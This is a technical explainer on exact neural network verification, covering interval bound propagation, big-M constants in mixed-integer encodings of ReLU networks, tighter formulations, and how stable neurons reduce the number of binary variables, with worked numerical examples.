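# Interval bounds as big-M constants and intermediate bounds in exact neural network verifiers

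## What exact verification is and why it needs bounds on every neuron

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input from a given region, or finding an input in that region on which it misbehaves. Testing can find such an input but can't prove that none exists. A region such as "every picture that differs slightly from this one in each pixel" contains far too many inputs to try, and good results on some of them prove nothing about the rest. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, worked on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Among other things, they proved that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. The field now has a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner,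 Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes how the organisers run every tool on standard cloud hardware and compare scalability and speed.

An exact verifier is a program that, given enough time, always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. Before it searches, it needs a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's value. Interval arithmetic is the method that takes the least computation to get those bounds.

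### The network and the question

Each neuron computes its pre-activation by adding a constant, called its bias, to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then outputs the pre-activation if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The last layer usually has no ReLU, because the network's outputs may need to be negative. *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (Fang and Serra, 2026) reports that the ReLU became the most common activation function within a few years of its adoption in deep networks, and has lost ground only to the architectures behind generative AI.

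Verifying a network f means determining whether its output f(x) has a given property for every input x in a given region. The region is usually a box, in which each input varies independently within its own interval. In the standard robustness question, each pixel of an image may change by at most ε, and the property is that the correct label keeps the highest score.

*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) gives an example from electricity grids. The input is an operating point of the grid, and the network has two outputs, y1 for "safe" and y2 for "unsafe". Suppose the operator knows that the grid stays safe within distance ε of some point, and wants a guarantee that the network classifies every point in that neighbourhood as safe. The verifier minimises y1 − y2 over the neighbourhood. If the minimum is positive, the guarantee holds. If it is negative,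 the minimising input is a counterexample.

Any property made of linear inequalities can be reduced to checking whether a single output is positive on the whole region. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) do this in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* by appending the property to the network as extra layers. The inequality c·y > b becomes an output neuron with weights c and bias −b, "and" becomes a minimum, and "or" becomes a maximum.

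### Exact and incomplete verifiers

An incomplete verifier works with an outer approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce on the region and probably some that it cannot. If the whole set satisfies the property, so does the network. If part of it does not, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the outputs that violate the property. Attacks can disprove the property by finding a counterexample, but they cannot certify that none exists.

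Attacks and incomplete methods can leave a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds on a network's error rate. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) examined a classifier of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, where each pixel could change by up to 0.4. A strong gradient-based attack produced a wrong label on 39.22% of the test images. The best earlier certificates from an incomplete method showed only that the true figure was at most 62.49%. The paper's exact verifier settled every image, taking about five seconds per image, and found that the true figure was 48.98%.

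An exact verifier can still run out of time. On another digit classifier, with only 500 ReLUs, the same verifier reached its 20-minute limit on about 16% of the images and left them undecided, as an incomplete verifier might.

### Why the problem is hard, and how the search works

All the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. If the verifier had the state of each ReLU, either active (passing its input on) or inactive (outputting 0), the network would be a linear function of its input plus a constant. Verification would then be a linear program (LP), which minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities and can be solved efficiently. But the states are not given, and n ReLUs have up to 2^n combinations of them. For one of the aircraft networks, which has 300 ReLUs, that is about 10^90. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so every known method takes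 exponential time in the worst case.

Usually, fewer combinations of neuron states occur than the worst case allows. Fang and Serra draw a network with five hidden neurons over the unit square, where only 12 of the 32 combinations occur. A verifier succeeds to the extent that it can discard impossible or harmless combinations many at a time.

A verifier can set up that search as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be integers. Each ReLU gets a binary variable, 1 for active and 0 for inactive, and linear constraints tie the neuron's output to that choice. Letting the binary variables take any value from 0 to 1 gives the LP relaxation. The relaxation allows every solution the MILP allows, so its minimum is at most the true minimum. If the relaxed minimum is positive, the property holds and the verifier can stop.

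Otherwise the solver uses branch and bound. It splits the problem into cases, such as one with a chosen ReLU active and one with it inactive, and computes a lower bound on the output in each. A case whose lower bound is above zero contains no counterexample, so the solver discards it and splits the remaining cases again. The output at any allowed input is an upper bound on the minimum, and the search ends if that output is negative. The splitting must eventually stop, because a case in which every ReLU has a fixed state is an LP. A verifier can also split the input box instead of the ReLUs, which Bunel and colleagues found highly effective on small problems with few inputs.

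A toy network from the same paper illustrates the steps. Its inputs, x1 and x2, each lie in [−2, 2]. Its two hidden neurons have pre-activations x1 + x2 and −x1 − x2, and its output is y = −a − b, where a and b are the respective ReLU outputs. The claim to prove is y > −5. Each pre-activation lies between −4 and 4, so a and b lie between 0 and 4. These bounds only guarantee y ≥ −8, which is too loose to prove the claim. The verifier then splits on the sign of x1 + x2. If the sum is positive or zero, b is 0 and a is at most 4, so y ≥ −4. If it is negative, a is 0 and b is at most 4, so again y ≥ −4. Both cases satisfy y > −5, so one split is enough to prove the claim.

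Exact verifiers either write the whole problem as a MILP for a general-purpose solver such as Gurobi or CPLEX, which runs its own branch and bound, or run a branch and bound designed for neural networks. The specialised verifiers bound each case mainly by propagating bounds through the layers. Bunel and colleagues argued for this design and reported speed-ups of almost two orders of magnitude over earlier methods in some cases.

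Both families need a lower bound l and an upper bound u on every hidden pre-activation, except where another neuron's bounds make one irrelevant. In a MILP, these bounds become the big-M constants, the coefficients that switch off a constraint when its binary variable takes one of its two values. In a branch-and-bound verifier, they are usually called intermediate bounds, and they determine the linear relaxation that replaces each ReLU. The bounds have to be valid, because a bound that is too narrow excludes values the network can take. They should also be tight, because loose bounds weaken the relaxation and leave more cases to search.

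Finding the best possible upper bound on a deep neuron means maximising its pre-activation over the region, which is itself a verification problem. Computing the best bounds for every neuron might therefore require solving thousands of hard problems to prepare for one. This makes a rule that needs almost no computation appealing.

### The interval rule

Suppose every output of the previous layer lies in a known interval, from l to u. To make a weighted sum as large as possible, take the upper end wherever the weight is positive and the lower end wherever it is negative. For the smallest value, do the reverse. With W⁺ for the weight matrix with its negative entries set to 0, W⁻ for the matrix with its positive entries set to 0, and b for the biases, the new bounds L and U on the pre-activations are:

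U = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

L = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

If a ReLU's input lies between L and U, its output lies between max(L, 0) and max(U, 0), because the ReLU never decreases as its input grows. These output bounds are then used to calculate the next layer's bounds, and so on to the network's output. This method is called interval arithmetic, or interval bound propagation (IBP), and it replaces the true set of values at each layer with a box.

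Equivalently, each interval can be represented by its centre and half-width. The affine step applies W and b to the centres as usual and multiplies the half-widths by the absolute values of W. This takes two matrix products per layer, where an ordinary evaluation takes one. Two papers on training robust networks, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) and *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019), both describe the computation as equivalent to two passes through the network.

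For the first layer over a box, the rule is exact. The inputs vary independently, so every input with a positive weight can be at its upper end while every input with a negative weight is at its lower end. At that corner of the box, the pre-activation equals U. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier therefore never uses a slower method for the first layer, because no method could improve on the interval. The argument depends on the region being a box. If the inputs must also satisfy a joint condition, such as having a sum of at most 1, that corner may lie outside the region and the bound may no longer be exact.

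From the second layer on, the values that feed a neuron are no longer independent, because they are all functions of the same inputs. A change in the input that raises one value may lower another. Interval arithmetic ignores these dependencies because it uses only the previous layer's bounds. The resulting bounds are valid but can be loose, since an end of the interval may correspond to a combination of values that no input produces. This looseness carries forward because each layer's bounds are used to compute the next layer's.

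### A small network to compute with

Let the inputs x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1]. The first layer computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and its ReLUs output h1 = max(x1 + x2, 0) and h2 = max(x1 − x2, 0). The second layer has four neurons, all of the form h1 + h2 + c, with c = 0, −2.5, −3.5 and −4.5.

In the first layer, both weights in x1 + x2 are positive, so the sum ranges from −1 − 1 = −2 to 1 + 1 = 2. For x1 − x2, the upper bound uses the largest x1 and the smallest x2, giving 1 − (−1) = 2, and the lower bound is −1 − 1 = −2. After the ReLUs, h1 and h2 both lie in [0, 2], so their sum has the interval [0, 4], which each constant c shifts.

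| Layer | Pre-activation | Interval box |
|---|---|---|
| First | x1 + x2 | [−2, 2] |
| First | x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] |
| Second | h1 + h2 | [0, 4] |
| Second | h1 + h2 − 2.5 | [−2.5, 1.5] |
| Second | h1 + h2 − 3.5 | [−3.5, 0.5] |
| Second | h1 + h2 − 4.5 | [−4.5, −0.5] |

The first-layer intervals are exact, and the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) reach their upper ends. The second layer's upper bounds are computed as if a single input reached both, but none does. For h1 + h2 to equal 4, both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 would have to equal 2. Adding the two equations gives x1 = 2, which is outside the box. The lower bound on h1 + h2 is exact, because both ReLUs output 0 at x1 = −1 and x2 = 0.

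The effect of the error depends on c. With c = −4.5, the interval lies entirely below zero, so the ReLU outputs 0 on the whole region and the overestimate does no harm. With c = −2.5 and c = −3.5, the intervals straddle zero, so a verifier cannot determine from the intervals alone whether those neurons ever become active.

### Where the practice began

Bunel and colleagues trace the first attempt to verify a neural network to Zakrzewski in 2001, for networks with one hidden layer. The practice of first computing bounds on every neuron dates from 2017 and 2018, when several groups tried to verify ReLU networks with MILP solvers or with satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine logical search with arithmetic. Their tools have since been superseded, but later verifiers build on the approaches they introduced.

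The crudest approach was to compute no individual bounds. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, encoded a network that balances a pole on a moving cart, using one "sufficiently large" constant M throughout. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, also used a very large M in place of infinity, but noted that it can be estimated quickly from the size of the weights and a box around the input region. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, recognized that a large M weakens the LP relaxation, so they used interval arithmetic to compute smaller constants. With these constants and their other encoding heuristics, they solved problems about a hundred times faster than with a plain MILP encoding.

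SMT-based verifiers began using interval arithmetic in 2017. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used a logic solver to choose the neurons' states and an LP solver to check whether those choices were compatible. The LP included a linear approximation of each ReLU, which required bounds, and interval arithmetic supplied the initial ones.

Others soon found interval bounds too loose to use alone. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, first let the MILP solver propagate the bounds, found that these could be rather inaccurate, and then computed tighter ones layer by layer. Tjeng and colleagues started every neuron with interval arithmetic and used linear programs only where a tighter bound could still improve the formulation. Their verifier handled a network with more than 100,000 ReLUs.

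## Writing a ReLU as constraints with big-M constants

A MILP can contain only linear constraints, and y = max(a, 0) has a bend at zero. The standard encoding gets round this with one binary variable and the two bounds on the neuron. Let a be the pre-activation, with l ≤ a ≤ u, let y be the output, and let δ be the binary variable (1 for active, 0 for inactive). Four inequalities link them:

y ≥ 0

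y ≥ a

y ≤ uδ

y ≤ a − l(1 − δ)

The big-M constants are u and −l. When δ = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ a, which together with y ≥ a forces y = a. Since y ≥ 0, the pre-activation a can't be negative. The third inequality becomes y ≤ u, which already holds because a ≤ u.

When δ = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ a then gives a ≤ 0. The fourth becomes a ≥ l, which also always holds. Each value of δ therefore makes one of the two big-M constraints redundant, and the other determines the output. At a = 0, both values of δ are feasible and give y = 0.

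The bounds matter only in the constraint that δ switches off, which must not exclude any value the pre-activation can take. The other constraints force y to its correct value whatever the bounds are. Incorrect bounds can therefore exclude a correct output from the MILP, but they can't admit a wrong one. Suppose u is 3 and some input gives a pre-activation of 5. With δ = 1 the output would have to be both 5 and at most 3, and with δ = 0 the pre-activation would have to be at most 0. Both are impossible, so the MILP excludes that input, even if it is a counterexample.

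The constraints exclude no input as long as l and u are valid, however loose they are. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proves that the constraints are equivalent to the ReLU and extends the result to a whole network by applying it to each neuron in turn. If the pre-activation ranges over [−1, 9], the constraints describe the same function with bounds [−1000, 1000] as with [−1, 9]. In exact arithmetic, a verifier that runs to the end reaches the same verdict with either pair, but it takes longer with the loose one. In practice, very large constants can also cause numerical problems.

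### The triangle relaxation

The extra time comes from the LP relaxation, in which δ may take any value from 0 to 1. To see which pairs (a, y) the relaxation allows, eliminate δ. Take an unstable neuron, so that l < 0 < u. The third inequality rearranges to δ ≥ y/u, and the fourth to δ ≤ (a − l − y)/|l|. A suitable δ exists only if the first limit is no greater than the second:

y/u ≤ (a − l − y)/|l|

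Multiplying out and collecting the terms in y gives

y ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l)

This is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Conversely, setting δ = y/u satisfies all the constraints for any point on or below the line with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ a. The relaxation is therefore the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its base is |l| and its height is u, so its area is |l|u/2.

The triangle is also the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u, so no convex relaxation based only on a neuron's l and u can be tighter. Tjeng and colleagues point out that Ehlers used the same relaxation, without binary variables, with his LP solver in 2017.

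Doubling both bounds quadruples the triangle's area. The largest vertical error is at a = 0, where the true output is 0 and the line is at |l|u/(|l| + u). This error is always less than the smaller of |l| and u, so one tight bound limits it even if the other is loose. With u = 1,000, the error is below 1 when l = −1 and 500 when l = −1,000.

Loose constants also make it harder to choose where to branch. Fang and Serra give the example of a neuron whose upper constant is 1,000. In the relaxation, an output of 1 needs a binary value of only 0.001, but in the true model any positive output requires a binary value of 1. If the relaxed solution has many such tiny values, the solver has little information about which neuron to split.

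### One constant or two

Several of the 2017 encodings, including that of Cheng and colleagues, used a single constant M for both inequalities. M then has to be at least as large as both −l and u, so M = max(−l, u), and the encoding behaves as if the neuron's range were [−M, M].

For a neuron with bounds [−1, 9], separate constants give the upper line y ≤ 9(a + 1)/10. A single constant has to be M = 9, which gives y ≤ (a + 9)/2.

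| Pre-activation a | True output | Largest y with separate constants | Largest y with M = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

At a = −1, the separate constants force the output to its correct value of 0, while the symmetric constant allows an output of 4 even though the neuron is inactive. Over the range the neuron can reach, the symmetric constant increases the area of the relaxation from 4.5 to 24.5.

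The symmetric version discards the smaller bound, which was limiting the error. This adds no error if l and u are equal in size, and adds the most for lopsided neurons like this one, which are off (or on) for nearly their whole range. The verifier has already computed both bounds, so keeping them separate takes no extra work. Tjeng and colleagues found that merging them slowed their verifier by about three orders of magnitude.

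### The maximum of several inputs

Image classifiers often contain max-pooling units, which output the largest of several inputs. (Average pooling is linear and needs no binary variables.) Let y = max(x₁, …, x_m), with each x_i between l_i and u_i. Tjeng and colleagues give each input its own binary variable δ_i, which is 1 for the input that supplies the maximum, and require the binaries to add up to 1. For every i there are two inequalities:

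y ≥ x_i

y ≤ x_i + (1 − δ_i)(U_i − l_i)

Here U_i is the largest upper bound among the other inputs. If δ_i = 1, the two inequalities force y = x_i. If δ_i = 0, some other input attains the maximum, so y is at most U_i. The upper constraint becomes y ≤ x_i + U_i − l_i, which excludes no valid value of y because x_i ≥ l_i makes the right-hand side at least U_i.

The encoding of a maximum can also leave out an input x_i if its upper bound u_i is no greater than the largest of the lower bounds, because some other input is always at least as large. Suppose three inputs have the intervals [0, 5], [1, 3] and [−2, 0.5]. The second is never below 1, so the encoding can omit the third. The first input's constant is then 3 − 0 = 3, and the second's is 5 − 1 = 4. A single constant for all three original inputs would have to be 5 − (−2) = 7.

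The ReLU is the special case max(a, 0), where a has interval [l, u] and 0 has interval [0, 0]. The formula gives a the constant 0 − l = −l and gives 0 the constant u − 0 = u. These are the two big-M constants from before.

### How the gaps build up with depth

In a network, the values allowed by one neuron's triangle relaxation become inputs to the next layer. The small network from earlier has inputs x1 and x2 in [−1, 1] and first-layer outputs h1 = max(x1 + x2, 0) and h2 = max(x1 − x2, 0). At x1 = x2 = 0, both outputs are 0, but the relaxation lets each take any value from 0 to 1 because both pre-activations have the bounds [−2, 2].

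The second-layer neuron with pre-activation h1 + h2 − 2.5 has interval [−2.5, 1.5]. At this input, its true pre-activation is −2.5, so its output is 0. In the relaxation, the pre-activation can rise to 1 + 1 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the neuron's triangle allows an output of 1.5 × (−0.5 + 2.5)/4 = 0.75. If h1 and h2 had kept their true values, the same triangle would have allowed only 0. The error therefore comes entirely from the first layer, and part of it reaches the second layer's output even though the relaxed pre-activation is still negative.

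Interval constants also get looser with depth. Suppose, as a simplified example, that every neuron in a network has no bias and 50 incoming weights, 25 equal to 0.1 and 25 equal to −0.1. If each output of one layer lies in [0, U], interval arithmetic puts each pre-activation in the next layer between −2.5U and 2.5U. The ReLU cuts off the negative half, leaving [0, 2.5U]. Ten layers multiply the bound by 2.5^10, or about 9,500.

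As in the small network, each bound assumes that many neurons reach their maximum at once, including neurons whose maxima require opposite values from the previous layer. This assumption gets less realistic with every layer, and the error in the bounds multiplies.

The constants usually grow exponentially in real networks too. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, plot this growth for a network with ten hidden layers. Computing the bounds with linear programs reduced the last layer's constants by about two orders of magnitude, but the growth was still exponential. With weights of 0.03, however, the simplified network would have a factor of 0.75 per layer, and its intervals would shrink. Since the constants depend on the size of the weights, Plate and colleagues could also reduce the constants by rescaling a trained network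 without changing its function.

A network with only a few layers can have big-M constants as loose as those of a much deeper network if the problem applies it repeatedly. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (Sosnin and Tsay, 2024) studies networks that control a physical system. To find the states the system can reach after several time steps, the MILP contains one copy of the network per step, and the bounds have to pass through every copy.

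### Leaving the constants to the solver

*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) describes big-M as the most widely used encoding, and *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) attributes its popularity to its simplicity. The alternatives either spare the modeller from choosing the constants or tighten the relaxation, but they all still need bounds.

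An indicator constraint is a rule of the form "if this binary variable has this value, then this inequality holds", which many modern solvers accept directly. Fischetti and Jo write the pre-activation as a difference, a = y − s, where y and s are both at least 0. This doesn't determine y, because adding the same amount to y and s leaves the difference unchanged. Two indicator constraints on the binary variable δ therefore force either y or s to be zero. They are "if δ = 0, then y ≤ 0" and "if δ = 1, then s ≤ 0".

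These rules contain no constants, but the solver still has to enforce them. It may convert them into big-M inequalities, which require finite bounds on y and s, or it may enforce them only by branching. If it only branches, then until it has branched on a neuron, the rules don't stop that neuron's y and s from growing together in the LP relaxation, and only separate bounds on the two variables can limit them.

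Fischetti and Jo kept the indicator constraints but put their own, tighter bounds on y and s, because the solver's bounds had proved inaccurate. That seems the sensible way to use indicator constraints in verification, since the quality of the relaxation still depends on the bounds.

### Tightening the relaxation of a single neuron

The triangle relaxation uses only l and u, but a verifier also has an interval for each input to the neuron. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) show in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* how much looser the big-M encoding is because it ignores those intervals.

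Their example is a neuron with pre-activation x1 + x2 − 1.5, where both inputs lie in [0, 1], so its bounds are l = −1.5 and u = 0.5. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 the pre-activation is −0.5, so the true output is 0, but the triangle allows y to be as large as 0.5 × (−0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 0.25. The inequality y ≤ 0.5·x2 holds at every point of the true graph and forces y to be 0 here. The triangle does not imply this inequality because its constraints depend on the inputs only through their weighted sum.

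The loss can grow without limit as the number of inputs increases. Suppose a neuron adds up n inputs, each in [−γ, γ], with n even. If the inputs alternate between γ and −γ, their sum is 0 and so is the true output. The bounds on the sum are −nγ and nγ, so the triangle allows an output of up to nγ/2.

Anderson and colleagues close this gap completely for a single neuron. For each input x_i with weight w_i, let p_i be the end of its interval that makes w_i·x_i smallest, and q_i the end that makes it largest. With b for the bias, their encoding has one inequality for every subset I of the inputs:

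y ≤ Σ_{i in I} w_i(x_i − p_i(1 − δ)) + (b + Σ_{i not in I} w_i·q_i)δ

If I contains all the inputs, this inequality is the big-M constraint y ≤ a − l(1 − δ), and if I is empty, it is the big-M constraint y ≤ uδ. The big-M encoding therefore keeps two of the family's 2^n inequalities. In the example, the subset containing only x2 gives y ≤ x2 − 0.5δ. Adding this to y ≤ 0.5δ gives 2y ≤ x2, the inequality missing from the triangle relaxation.

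The resulting encoding is ideal, which means that every corner of its LP relaxation has a binary value of exactly 0 or 1. In the full-length version of the paper, Anderson and colleagues note that the big-M encoding is also ideal when the ReLU's input is a single variable, but not when it is a weighted sum over a box. They also warn that the property applies to each neuron separately. A network built from ideal encodings need not have an exact relaxation as a whole, so errors passed from layer to layer become smaller but do not disappear.

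A solver can't include all 2^n inequalities for a neuron with hundreds of inputs, but it doesn't need to. It can start from the big-M encoding, solve the relaxation, and add the inequality that the current solution violates most. Each input contributes one of two terms to the right-hand side, depending on whether it belongs to I, so the solver can find this inequality by choosing the smaller term for each input, which takes time linear in the number of inputs. Inequalities added in this way are called cuts.

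Anderson and colleagues tested the cuts on 100 robustness problems for a small digit classifier, with a limit of 30 minutes each. Solving took 174 seconds on average with the cuts, compared with 1,233 seconds for the big-M encoding with Gurobi's general-purpose cuts. The big-M runs timed out on 79 of the 100 problems, so this sevenfold speed-up probably understates the difference.

The comparison on a larger classifier covered only the bounds at the root, before any branching. A few rounds of the new cuts improved the bound by 15% in about 8 seconds, while Gurobi's cuts improved it by 18% but took 613 seconds. Both bounds were still far from proving robustness, so this result is about the speed of bounding and doesn't show that the cuts make larger networks verifiable.

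An older ideal encoding needs no cuts, but it adds a copy of all the inputs for every neuron. On the larger classifier, Gurobi couldn't solve even this encoding's LP relaxation within half an hour.

### Grouping a neuron's inputs

Between the two extremes lies an encoding that treats the inputs in groups. Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, divide the inputs of a neuron into N groups and write s_k for the weighted sum over group k. Each group gets one extra continuous variable v_k, which equals s_k when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive. The output is then y = v_1 + … + v_N + bδ. If s_k lies between L_k and U_k, two pairs of constraints tie v_k to the binary:

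δL_k ≤ v_k ≤ δU_k

(1 − δ)L_k ≤ s_k − v_k ≤ (1 − δ)U_k

Two further inequalities ensure that the pre-activation has the right sign in each state. With a single group, the relaxation is the same as that of big-M, and with one group per input it is as tight as the ideal encoding. Splitting a group always tightens the relaxation, but it also makes the LP larger in every case the solver has to bound.

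The choice of which inputs share a group matters. Suppose the weights are 1, 1, 100 and 100. If an input with weight 1 shares a group with one of weight 100, the heavier input almost entirely determines the group's bounds, which barely constrain the lighter one. Tsay and colleagues therefore sort the inputs by weight and group similar ones together. Random or deliberately uneven groups did worse in their tests, sometimes worse than plain big-M.

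A few groups were usually enough. Across the experiments, the grouped encodings solved 25% more problems than big-M within an hour and were 2.2 times as fast on average on the problems they solved. In one set of robustness problems for a colour-image classifier, big-M solved 40, two groups solved 72 and four groups solved only 35. The tighter relaxation of four groups evidently didn't make up for the bigger LPs.

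Each s_k also needs bounds, which can come from interval arithmetic or from two linear programs per group. For the robustness problems, Tsay and colleagues used linear programs with a limit of five seconds each, and used the interval bound when one timed out. In a small test network, the bounds from linear programs made the relaxation much tighter than interval bounds did. A better encoding therefore doesn't make up for loose bounds, but the grouped encoding does help even without LP tightening. On a digit classifier with two layers of 100 neurons, using two groups raised the number of solved problems from 38 to 59.

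| Encoding | Added for a neuron with n inputs | Relaxation | Bounds it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M | One binary | Triangle | l and u on the pre-activation |
| Indicator constraints | One binary, one variable s | Triangle if the solver converts them with the same bounds | The same, from the modeller or the solver |
| Ideal, with cuts | One binary, and cuts from a family of 2^n inequalities | Tightest for one neuron over a box of inputs | An interval for every input to the neuron |
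| N groups | One binary, N continuous variables | Between big-M and ideal | An interval for every group's weighted sum |

*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) mentions a tight formulation from 2025 that represents a piecewise-linear function as the difference of two convex functions.

In their October 2026 tutorial on embedding trained networks in optimisation models, Fang and Serra recommend starting with the simple encoding, using big-M constraints with any MILP solver or indicator constraints where the solver supports them. They also list software packages that generate the constraints automatically.

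They treat the tighter encodings as an advanced option and compare the situation to the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. That problem has a compact encoding with a weak relaxation and an exponentially large one with a strong relaxation, and the large one is faster to solve. For ReLU networks, big-M corresponds to the compact encoding, and they think nobody has yet found a practical counterpart to the large one.

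## Removing integer variables for neurons whose state is known

A ReLU needs a binary variable only if its state can change within the region. If l ≥ 0, the pre-activation a is never negative, so the neuron is always active and the verifier can write y = a. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always inactive and the verifier can write y = 0. In both cases the neuron is stable, and one equation replaces the four inequalities and the binary variable. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable and keeps the inequalities and the binary variable. The number of free binary variables therefore equals the number of unstable neurons, as *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* notes.

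The equation is exact, so a stable neuron also adds no error to the LP relaxation. A solver could derive it from the big-M constraints. If l > 0, the inequalities y ≥ a and y ≤ a − l(1 − δ) can both hold only if δ = 1, even in the relaxation. The important step is finding bounds tight enough to show that the neuron is stable.

In the small network from earlier, the six neurons would need six binary variables without bounds. The interval boxes settle two of them:

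| Pre-activation | Interval box | Encoding |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | [−2, 2] | Binary variable |
| x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] | Binary variable |
| h1 + h2 | [0, 4] | y = h1 + h2 |
| h1 + h2 − 2.5 | [−2.5, 1.5] | Binary variable |
| h1 + h2 − 3.5 | [−3.5, 0.5] | Binary variable |
| h1 + h2 − 4.5 | [−4.5, −0.5] | y = 0 |

Four binary variables remain, so the number of state combinations falls from 64 to 16. The neurons with c = −2.5 and c = −3.5 are also always inactive, because h1 + h2 never exceeds 2, but interval bounds are too loose to show this.

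A stable neuron can be removed from the model entirely. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) gives an example with four inputs in [−1, 1] and four hidden neurons. One pre-activation is the second input plus 2, which lies in [1, 3]. The neuron is always active, so this expression enters the objective directly and three ReLUs remain.

Interval bounds over a box are exact in the first layer, so they find every stable neuron in a network with a single hidden layer. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) uses them this way in its MILPs. In deeper layers, interval bounds can miss stable neurons, but valid bounds never classify an unstable neuron as stable.

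### Merging a stable layer into the next

If every neuron in a layer is stable, the whole layer is a linear function plus a constant, and the next layer can absorb it. Let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. If the stable layer has input x, weights W₁ and biases b₁, its output is D(W₁x + b₁). The pre-activations of the next layer, with weights W₂ and biases b₂, are then

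W₂DW₁x + W₂Db₁ + b₂

The next layer can therefore take x directly as input, with weights W₂DW₁ and biases W₂Db₁ + b₂. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) prove in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* that this leaves the network's output unchanged.

Merging can also tighten interval bounds. Suppose the inputs of the small network are restricted to x1 in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [−0.5, 0.5]. Both first-layer pre-activations then lie in [0, 1.5], so both neurons are always active. Without merging, interval arithmetic bounds h1 and h2 separately and puts their sum in [0, 3], so the neuron with pre-activation h1 + h2 − 2.5 is unstable. After merging, x2 cancels and the sum becomes (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1, which lies in [1, 2]. The neuron's upper bound is now 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so it is always inactive. The other three second-layer neurons are stable too, so the MILP needs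 no binary variables.

A single unstable neuron prevents a layer from merging completely. In *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020) don't expect to merge whole layers of trained networks in practice, except on a very small input domain.

### Why a small region has more stable neurons

The small network needs four binary variables on the full square and none on a part with one-eighth of its area. The first-layer rule shows why shrinking the region helps. Suppose each input x_j may change by at most ε from a given point, and a₀ is the neuron's pre-activation at that point. Its interval then has centre a₀ and half-width ε·Σ|w_j|, so the neuron is stable exactly when

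|a₀| ≥ ε·Σ|w_j|

If a neuron reads a 784-pixel image through weights with an average absolute value of 0.02, its absolute weights add up to 15.68. With ε = 0.1, the half-width of its pre-activation interval is about 1.57, so the neuron is stable around any image where its pre-activation is 2. Over the whole domain, where every pixel ranges from 0 to 1, the half-width is 7.84 and the interval is centred on the pre-activation at a uniformly grey image. The neuron is stable over the whole domain only if that pre-activation is at least 7.84 in absolute value.

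The limits on pixel values narrow the intervals further. A black pixel can't get darker, so with ε = 0.1 its interval is [0, 0.1], half as wide as that of a mid-grey pixel. Deeper layers also benefit, because they receive narrower intervals, including one of width zero from every inactive neuron.

Stability over the whole domain is much rarer. A first-layer neuron is always active on [0, 1]^n only if its bias is at least as large as the combined size of its negative weights. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam trained digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 25, 50 or 100 neurons, with 31 networks for each setting. They found no neurons that were stable over the whole domain when they trained without regularisation. With a small penalty on the weights' absolute values, about 29% of the neurons in the widest networks were stable, and accuracy was slightly higher than without the penalty.

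Tjeng and colleagues found that more neurons became unstable as they enlarged the region around each image. In a network trained to be robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the number of unstable neurons rose sharply just after 0.102. Training had evidently made the neurons stable on regions of the size it was designed for, but not on slightly larger ones.

A verifier therefore has to compute new bounds for each image. It could reuse bounds computed once for the whole domain, but they would determine the state of far fewer neurons and slow the later search.

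### Labels and pooling inputs that cannot win

If the bounds rule out all but one input to a maximum, the maximum equals that input and needs no binary variables. For example, suppose a max-pooling unit has three inputs with intervals [4, 6], [1, 3] and [−2, 0.5]. The first is always the largest, so the unit outputs it unchanged, like an active ReLU.

Bounds can rule out a classifier's labels in the same way. A robustness check compares the correct label's score with the maximum over the wrong labels, so Tjeng and colleagues drop a label if its upper bound is below the lower bound of another output.

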